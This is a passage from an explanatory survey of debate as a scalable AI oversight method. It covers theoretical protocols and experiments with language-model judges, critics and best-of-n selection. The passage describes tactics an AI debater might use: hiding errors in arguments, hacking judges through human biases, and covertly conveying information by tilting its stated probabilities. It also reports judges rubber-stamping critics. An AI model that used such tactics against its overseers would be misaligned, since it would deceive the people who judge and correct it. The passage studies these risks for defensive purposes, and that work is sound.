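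This is a direct problem for the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Longer reasoning would be enough for the critic if checking is merely tedious, but would help very little if finding the error is like factoring, because the work of finding it would then grow far faster than the effort of hiding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument when it is either small enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

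### Writing the whole argument out

One way to deal with hidden errors is to make Alice write out every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) take this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work.

In the simplest version, Alice writes a complete transcript of her reasoning, in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it and points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge rules on that step. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, only a little more than it takes to find the answer. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the transcript is, whereas the 2018 proof allowed it to grow with the length of the computation. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited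 computing power, so telling the truth is easier than lying in this setting.

Alice's trick with RSA-2048 would fail here because she can no longer leave a claim unexplained and rely on Bob being unable to refute it. To support the claim that there are no factors below *X*, she would have to show her work for every candidate, and there are far too many to write down.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version allows for judgements that vary at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets it out in detail. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the transcript is a 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends. The debaters then jointly generate a random number that neither can rig, and this number determines the bit. Bob can halt the debate at any step by objecting to Alice's probability.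 The judge then takes many independent samples of that step and compares their average with her figure. If the difference exceeds a fixed tolerance, Alice loses; otherwise Bob loses. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

The number of samples depends on how much the final answer could shift when the probabilities of single steps shift slightly, a quantity called *K* in the proof. It does not depend on the length of the argument. But the number is still very large, roughly 20 million when *K* = 1, according to the formula that Holland and colleagues give. If the disputed step is a human judgement, each sample is a separate human answer. The theorem does not show that this much judging is feasible.

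The theory also gives a reason to have an opponent. Earlier results show that a judge with little computing power can verify the work of a single powerful prover by asking well-chosen questions. In the version published in 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these results need a precise mathematical definition of correctness. Human judgement is more like a black box, which the judge can consult but not inspect, and the main single-prover theorems are false in that setting. Two competing provers can still make efficient checking possible.

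The main drawback is that Alice must be able to write the full argument. She may know something from long experience, or recognise a pattern, without being able to break it down into steps that a layperson would accept. In the software example, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works before Bob raised any objections. Experiments with reasoning models are very different from this arrangement, since the opponent sees only a short argument.

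### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, brings back the practice of following one branch of a large argument. Bob no longer has to find the error. As the estimator, he only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw from Bob's probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
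2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities selects one combination, and a rule agreed in advance determines whether it would make the current claim true. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it. Bob's reward is the reverse of hers.
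5. Alice chooses one subclaim and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The stakes increase by the same factor, ρ, each round. With three rounds of subclaims and ρ = 4, the opening reward is worth at most 1/256, the later comparisons are worth up to 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the final human judgement is worth up to 1. A dishonest Bob might start with a false probability and try to move gradually back towards the truth before the judge sees anything. Because the stakes rise, an honest Alice gains more by catching him than she could have lost earlier.

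In the example with 100 subclaims, Bob knows that Alice's answer is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. When she produces her subclaims, he replies that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a 99 percent chance of being true. Every combination drawn from Bob's probabilities contains one false subclaim, which makes the answer false. This agrees with his initial probability of zero, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

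She then has to pick a subclaim for the judge. If she says that 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Over 100 such debates she would expect to gain 0.01 ninety-nine times and lose 0.99 once, for a net gain of zero. Saying that 99 percent is too high also gains her nothing on average. She could do better only if she had a better idea than Bob of which subclaims are true, and she doesn't. She has also missed the opening reward, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right, so Bob wins without finding the error.

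The general proof relies on indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as Alice cannot exploit the inaccuracy, meaning that, on average over the questions, she cannot distinguish the real truth values from ones drawn from his probabilities. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of truth values the same probability. If Alice has a way to detect a difference, the proof uses it to correct him, and repeats this until she has none left. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of corrections is limited. Each correction uses only abilities Alice already has, so Bob needs only a limited multiple of her computing power.

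Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, so the procedure shows that a suitable Bob exists but cannot produce him. Training would have to find him some other way. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, because Bob has to consider every combination. For *q* subclaims, it contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*). This factor is 128 for two subclaims but has 93 digits for 100, so the theorem is useful only if Alice presents a few subclaims at a time.

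### Arguments that a single mistake can overturn

Suppose Alice is honest and all 100 of her subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can still reply that exactly one is false and it could be any of them. Alice sends a subclaim to the judge, who confirms it, and she gains 0.01, whereas in the dishonest case she gained nothing on average. Her average gain differs by only 0.01 between the two cases, which is no better than when Bob had to guess.

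The protocol can therefore reward an honest Alice properly only if her argument is stable. Suppose the truth values of the subclaims change at random, and each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε. An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 100, since a 1 percent chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false.

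Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most published studies support the use of a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. To deny the claim, Bob would have to assign a substantial chance of error to at least some good studies, and Alice could send one of those to the judge.

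Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show that this kind of stability is equivalent to a known quantity in complexity theory, fractional block sensitivity. It also determines how easily a critic can find an error by sampling the subclaims at random:

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity (ρ) | Chance that one random pick finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
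| All of 100 subclaims must be true | 1 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 said to be in favour | 1 | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 66 said to be in favour | 17 | about 4 | about 1 in 4 |

The chances in the last column apply when a false conclusion has the fewest possible errors and the critic picks among the subclaims that Alice says are true.

Dividing the argument differently doesn't help when every part is essential. Alice could group her 100 subclaims into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on for seven levels. Each level would have a sensitivity of only 2, but the sensitivities multiply to 128 over the seven levels.

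The theorem's second condition is that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim the debate might reach. If she meets both conditions, she earns at least a known minimum on average. A dishonest Alice earns less against a good enough Bob, even if her argument is unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can answer. The protocol may therefore reject a true answer whose only argument is unstable, but it should not systematically reward a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this tradeoff because the judge cannot tell true from false when an argument is unstable.

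The theorem's conditions are strict. For the theorem to guarantee that Alice will be right about at least 95 percent of questions, with ρ = 4 and three levels, each condition must hold for all but about 4 in 100,000 questions. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any particular one. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it as well as he can. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Anyone building a safety case on debate would need to use the corrected conditions.

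Some of the most useful arguments are fragile. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and a program can fail because of one line. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice provide many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. For mathematics, they suggest having a computer check formal proofs and saving debate for claims that rest on accumulated evidence. They also think people should distrust any argument that combines many imprecise human judgements and would fail if one were wrong.

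Li and colleagues have a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the argument, and if it exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they debate that one next. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, so with three rounds and ρ = 4 he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of winning the debate. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give him a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once, whereas a complete search would cover nearly a million subclaims if each claim had 99.

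This version has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate because they hold for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that if the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, the number of human judgements cannot fall much below ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. Better rules for choosing subclaims therefore cannot solve the problem of fragile arguments. A better protocol would have to use more information about how people judge, but every theoretical treatment of debate so far has used the black-box assumption.

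### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate with language models on the QuALITY reading-comprehension questions. The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The prover was given a claim that a particular answer was correct and had to break it into subclaims, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote.

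Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration to improve its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent gives 0.25. They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for making arguments that led to correct answers.

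Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far training had moved the prover from the original model stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou say that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50 percent throughout, even though its input included the passage.

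According to Guan and Hou, incoherent subclaims made the judge models' verdicts unreliable, which gave the estimator poor data to learn from. As a result, its probabilities contained no consistent errors that the prover could learn to exploit. They call this a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and say it does not refute the framework.

That seems right, because the theorem describes what happens once Bob responds well to Alice, and these models never came close to that. The honest Alice in the theorem can also divide a question into sensible subclaims and answer all of them, which this prover could not do. The proof does not show that ordinary training would find a good Bob. The result is therefore only limited evidence about using the protocol. The prover received only about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations, and the models were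 small and had no training in long reasoning. The debates were also too shallow to test whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments.

Guan and Hou sometimes claim more than this. They call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they list the models' small size among the likely causes. They also write in their summary that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. They recommend first training the estimator on a clean set of subclaims, then training the two models together, and testing hidden flaws only after that works.

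### Judges who share a mistake

The proofs about human oversight treat a person's answer to a simple enough question as correct by definition. Doubly-efficient debate allows for answers that vary at random by averaging them, but averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most people make.

A mistake of this kind could do more damage in a debate than in an ordinary survey, because a debater can look for it. Suppose an argument ends in a million simple steps and people misjudge one in every thousand. Even if Alice has made no errors, the judge would wrongly rule against her at about a thousand of those steps. The halving game saves the judge a great deal of work by having them check only one step, but Bob chooses the path to that step, so he needs to know of only one that the judge would get wrong to win the debate.

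Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem of systematic human error. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Voudouris and colleagues on judge hacking that exploits people's biases. Researchers have since looked for this behaviour in training experiments with model judges.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for mistakes in checking, though it covers a person questioning a single model rather than a debate. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application. This is more realistic than assuming a perfect judge, but the rates could be hard to estimate, because people might make few mistakes on ordinary questions and many more on questions an AI system selected to confuse them.

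A judge can also reach the right verdict and still be left with a biased impression. Holland and colleagues studied a debater, Alice, who wants to win and also to convey something unrelated to the question. Doubly-efficient debate tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities, so she can tilt many of them slightly in the same direction without losing. The amount of information she conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check for a consistent tilt across a series of recent rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work.

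## Tests without training, where the judge sees the whole problem

The theoretical results assume a judge who can reliably check one small step. Weak language models often can't, and researchers have tested how much this matters by running debates in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. In 2024, judges in such debates were about as accurate as when they answered alone. In 2026 experiments with newer models, debate produced clear gains for some pairs of models and none for others. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and the judges may have trusted that message more than they checked it.

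### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues ran the 2024 comparison on 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. On three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. On five others, covering school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and academic subjects, everyone had the same information. The ninth set used college-level questions with pictures that everyone could see. GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions, appeared twice, once unchanged and once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read.

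Gemini Pro 1.5 debated itself for three rounds, thinking privately before each turn of up to 150 words. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks, but half of the consultants were defending false answers. Debate compared less favourably with the judge answering unaided.

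When the judge lacked the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma, but all of them did better when they read the article themselves. When everyone had the same text, debate helped GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not significant (*p* = 0.1). Gemma and Gemini Pro 1.5 were more accurate without debate. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, was no weaker than the debaters. So when the judge had the text, debate helped little or not at all in the two cases closest to its intended use.

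The judge's own reasoning was part of the problem. The researchers read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

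Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues also did not find the strong link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy that Khan and colleagues had reported for short stories. More persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy when the judge lacked the article, but made little difference when everyone had the same information.

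Debate looked better when the stronger model could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where a second debater had to oppose the choice, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Because the stronger model chose correctly on 84 percent of the text questions without an article, a five-point drop in the judge's accuracy when the model was right would cancel a gain of about 26 points when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was roughly the same in both formats for the strongest judge, and lower in debate for the weaker judges. A developer might still prefer debate for training, where accepting a wrong answer reinforces it.

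### A critic that can agree

Elasky and colleagues returned to this setting in May 2026 with much stronger models. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic works through it and says whether it agrees and why, so neither has to defend an assigned answer. Both then write two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct.

They compare this with three simpler formats. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution for two rounds without a critic. In the second format, the judge sees only the solution, and in the third, the solution and the critic's first message. Wherever possible, the judge sees the same solution in all four formats, so differences between the formats come from the messages about it.

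The coding task uses 976 programming-competition problems from the CodeContests+ collection, and a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic task uses 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

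All of the models can reason at length before they answer, but the experiment did not vary how long they reasoned. It can therefore show whether debate works with models of this kind, but not whether longer reasoning makes it work better. According to the appendix on generation settings, each speech had a fixed budget, but its size is not reported. One debate about an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle used about 108,000 tokens in total with the Claude Opus models and 90,000 with the Gemini models, and a debate about a coding problem used about 60,000 with the larger Qwen models.

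### Scoring a judge by macro-F1

When most solutions are correct, a judge can be accurate without catching any mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. One judge accepts all 100. Another accepts 55 of the correct solutions and 15 of the wrong ones. Both are right 70 percent of the time, but only the second rejects any of the 30 wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions, which gives the two kinds equal weight. The F1 score for correct solutions is twice the number of correct solutions the judge labelled correct, divided by the sum of the number it labelled correct and the number that were correct. The score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way. The first judge scores 2 × 70 / (100 + 70) = 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, because it found none. The second judge scores 2 × 55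 / (70 + 70) = 0.79 for correct solutions and 2 × 15 / (30 + 30) = 0.50 for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is 0.41 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second. Gains below are given in points of 0.01.

### Gains for three pairs out of five

Debate raised macro-F1 over open consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models and did nothing measurable for the other two:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) |
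|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The first of these gains depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct an independent test of the code. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more reliable, so they give the overall range as 7 to 16 points. They did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt.

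Debate improved on consultancy mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions. These errors fell from 16.0 to 8.7 percent of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3 to 8.3 percent for Gemini, and from 27.7 to 18.5 percent for Opus. Judges rejected few correct solutions in either format. For a developer who wants to use the verdicts as rewards, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones.

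When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution and no arguments, it was too sceptical, and 21.0 percent of its verdicts rejected a correct solution. Debate cut this to 0.8 percent, but wrong acceptances rose slightly, from 16.0 to 18.5 percent. In this case the critic helped mostly by confirming good solutions that the judge could not have found itself.

Adding a second consultant did not improve scores the way adding a critic did. When two consultants independently solved the same coding problem and defended their solutions, the larger Qwen pair's score did not change significantly and the smaller pair's fell by 5.6 points. The benefit of debate on these problems therefore doesn't seem to come just from using more computation.

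### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when both the critic can tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge checks the critic's claims for itself.

The first part fits all five pairs. In the three successful pairs, the critic's own verdicts scored roughly 12 to 20 points higher than the unaided judge's, based on the published error rates. The smaller Qwen critic scored only 0.7 points higher than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic scored slightly lower. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two for which debate failed, so that more obvious explanation does not account for the difference.

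The evidence for the second part comes from transcripts. A Claude Opus model read a sample of verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code or testing a rule on the example grids. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the successful pairs had checked in at least 78 percent of cases in every format. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82 percent of cases in consultancy but only 31 percent in debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67 to 53 percent. After a critic's argument, these two judges tended to summarise the discussion instead of examining the solution.

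One coding problem asks for a tree (a branching diagram) with a given number of nodes, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program refused only totals smaller than the number of nodes, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge that saw only the program accepted it after checking that it worked on the examples from the problem statement. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge rederived it, then invented a test that neither debater had run, with three nodes and a total of 3. It found that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

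The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler problem. For an input of 0, the program printed 4 instead of the correct output, 1. The critic identified this input but misreported what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish the condition. Both parts of the condition failed for the same two pairs, so the results can't show whether either part is enough on its own. The records of checking are also uncertain, because no person confirmed the Claude model's labels and one of the judges it assessed was also a Claude model.

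### Checking the critic or following it

In the three successful pairs, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's own. A judge that carefully tested every objection might achieve this, but so would one that copied the critic's verdict. The difference matters for oversight because a developer could use a trustworthy critic's verdicts directly, without a judge, but would need the judge to notice when the critic is untrustworthy.

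*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a blog post rewritten in June, compares how three judges did when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall, the share of the relevant solutions that the judge labelled correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong for the larger Qwen pair, from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss, and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smaller Qwen pair. They conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic despite instructions to verify solutions for themselves.

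That is hard to reconcile with the May paper, in which the larger Qwen judge checked its work in 98 percent of the correct verdicts reviewed. That judge's recall fell the most of the three. But the new figures don't show complete deference either, because a judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. Critics also tend to be wrong about harder problems, on which the judge would have made more mistakes anyway. Judges most likely rely heavily on the critic and sometimes overrule it, but the figures don't show how much of their accuracy comes from checking.

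Results with a stronger judge support the same conclusion. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen pair's debates but replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model. The score for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score for debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was no longer statistically significant. The stronger judge made better use of the solution and the proposer's defence, but was no better at overcoming the critic's errors.

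Those errors mostly consist of accepting wrong solutions. On the logic puzzles, critics objected to a correct solution in fewer than 2 percent of cases. In at least 85 percent of the reviewed cases where they accepted a wrong solution, they had adopted the proposer's view of the problem instead of testing it against the examples. False objections were more common in coding, at 3 to 11 percent of cases. A critic can trace a program incorrectly, for instance by skipping the line that updates a counter, and produce a bug report that looks convincing to a judge who can't run the code.

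In every pair, the judge and critic came from the same model family. A reader of the blog post suggested that this could help the judge understand the critic, or cause both to miss the same mistakes. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned to test critics from other families.

### One critique is enough

Rebuttals had little effect on the results. When the judge in a successful pair saw the full debate, it gave the same verdict as it had after the critic's first message in 94 to 99 percent of cases, and the differences in macro-F1 were not statistically significant. The smallest Qwen judge changed its verdict more often. After the extra speeches, it accepted 104 solutions it had previously rejected and rejected 28 it had accepted, but its overall score did not improve.

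Elasky and colleagues told a reader that they count every speech as a rebuttal because both sides' positions are visible before the speeches begin. Leaving out the rebuttals saves a good deal of money. With the Opus models, judging an existing solution cost about $0.76 with one critique and $1.55 with a full debate. With the larger Qwen models, it cost about $0.02 and $0.06.

Extra rounds also failed to help judges in the 2024 experiments and the short-story debates. Coding problems and grid puzzles may not need many rounds, because one failing input or mismatched cell is enough to refute a solution. These models also weren't trained to use rebuttals, and these tests don't show what effect such training would have.

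### Results on mathematics

The June post added hard competition mathematics, with between 721 and 745 problems for each pair of models. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores:

| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Solution and critique | Open consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
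| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges scored higher with debate than with open consultancy. But they did worse in consultancy than when they saw only the solution, because the proposer's defence persuaded them to accept wrong answers. Compared with the solution alone, full debate was about five points better for the larger Qwen pair, no better for gpt-oss and five points worse for the smaller Qwen pair. Some of debate's apparent benefit therefore comes from undoing the harm of a one-sided defence. A developer could avoid that harm with less compute by not letting the proposer defend its solution.

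Full debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of task and model pair across code, logic and mathematics, but it beat the solution alone by more than a point in only four. In their post, Elasky and colleagues write that debate helped in "five of eight pairings" and had no effect on "the other two", which leaves one pairing unaccounted for. Their more detailed list has three failures: the smaller Qwen pair in code and mathematics, and gpt-oss in code. They may have meant two pairs of models, although debate with gpt-oss succeeded in mathematics by their measure.

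The mathematical results also call for caution because solutions are graded by comparing a single final answer with the key. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the main experiments in May for this reason. In one pilot debate, the critic agreed with a solution whose number was right even though neither side had justified its central step. The debate counted as a success because the number matched the key, although the critic had failed to point out the gap.

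Faulty answer keys can distort the results of debate in other ways. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, judges seemed to accept 90 percent of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark. For one problem, the description implied that a series of dates should contain ten entries, but the correct answer under the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that matched the description, and the judge reasonably accepted them, but both programs failed the test. An automated review found at least one fault in 57 percent of the 1,140 problems. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers moved away from a benchmark on which debate had done badly, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

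### Julian Michael's objections

Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 and 2024 short-story experiments, raised two objections in the comments on the post. One was that macro-F1 could favour debate even if debate gave the judge no information. In the earlier example with 70 correct solutions out of 100, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.41, while one that tosses a coin for each solution would score about 0.48. Neither can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the coin-tosser scores higher because it accepts and rejects equally often. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept, so it could score lower than debate for this reason alone.

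Elasky and colleagues agreed that the problem was real and estimated its size. For the larger Qwen pair in code, a judge that accepted as many solutions as the real one, but picked them at random, would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. The difference explains about one point of a 14-point gain. They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. A judge that guesses at random has an expected balanced accuracy of 50 percent, however often it accepts.

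On this measure, debate still beat consultancy in code, by 14.0 points for Gemini, 13.1 for Opus and 14.3 for the larger Qwen pair. In mathematics, it led by 6.3 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.8 for gpt-oss. The other three differences were small and not statistically significant. Debate improved ordinary accuracy by less in most cases; for the larger Qwen pair, the gain was 7.6 points in code and 2.5 in mathematics. So the choice of metric did not create the effect, though it can make the practical benefit look larger than it is.

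Michael also objected that a critic that is free to agree is not an adversary. He said the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with extra steps, and he thought oversight research should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accept the description and hope to train models in both the adversarial and cooperative versions of the game. In the cooperative version, the proposer and critic would compete for reward only when they disagreed. If they agreed, neither would gain reward, and both would lose reward if they were wrong.

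This objection makes the results weaker evidence on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The critic in these experiments has no incentive to mislead the judge, and wrong solutions are mostly ordinary mistakes. The results show that some weaker models can benefit from a stronger model's review. It is harder to tell whether they could resist a strong model trying to deceive them. The 2024 experiments, which forced the debaters to disagree, found less benefit, but they also used much weaker models.

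### Wider gaps in ability

Debate has to keep working as the gap in ability between debaters and judges grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code and a wargame. They considered nested oversight, in which a weaker model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in Elo rating, but it became less likely to succeed in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

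This is compatible with the finding that debate gained more over consultancy when the Qwen judge was weaker. A weak judge does badly with a consultant, so a good critic has more room to improve its verdicts, but the judge can still make more mistakes overall than a stronger one. A wide gap didn't prevent gains on the logic puzzles, where Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight on its own. But checking a proposed rule against a few examples is much easier than discovering the rule, and the judge may have less of an advantage on other tasks.

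### Finding the actual error

Most debate experiments score only the verdict, so a judge who rejects a wrong solution for a bad reason still gets full marks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can say if a solution is flawed and then identify the error. Its five collections of worked solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Experts marked which solutions or sentences were flawed and, for most of them, where the error was or why it was wrong.

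On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at saying what was wrong. The best model found the first error in 69 percent of the flawed solutions. When o3 had a correct solution as well as the flawed one, its account of the first error matched the expert's 79 percent of the time. Part of the shortfall therefore came from disagreement about where the first error was, but models also missed errors that they could find when given a correct solution.

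In the hardest test, the arguments reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in only 40 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for the human baseline. The low human score suggests that some of the expert descriptions were ambiguous. Even so, a debate judge would often face such arguments, for example from a critic who correctly rejects a program but invents the bug. Rewarding that critic would reinforce a false argument, yet the verdict would count as a success under macro-F1.

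Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and used a Claude model to decide whether each description of an error matched the expert's. People or models had inserted many of the flaws on request, and debaters trained to win might hide errors in different places. The solutions are also shorter than the arguments debate is supposed to handle. Those about law, surgery and Lojban average between 10 and 13 sentences.

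## Best-of-n tests: picking the arguments that win

The debaters in the previous experiments had not been trained to win debates. Training could make them more accurate or merely more convincing. Best-of-n, which keeps whichever of several drafts the judge prefers, can test this without the expense of a full training run. Khan and colleagues used it to make individual debaters more persuasive. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment (cited by Kenton and colleagues as Gould and colleagues) applied it to both sides of a debate and measured how often the winning solutions were correct. Adding a critic generally made the winning solutions more accurate, but choosing the critic's most convincing attacks made no measurable difference.

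### Why selection resembles training

The main evidence for using best-of-n in place of reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one large model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. They then used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers. As a smaller model's score for the answers rose, the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

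They measured how far each method had moved the language model from its starting point by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for *n* = 10 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000, the largest number they tried. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the true score follows the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

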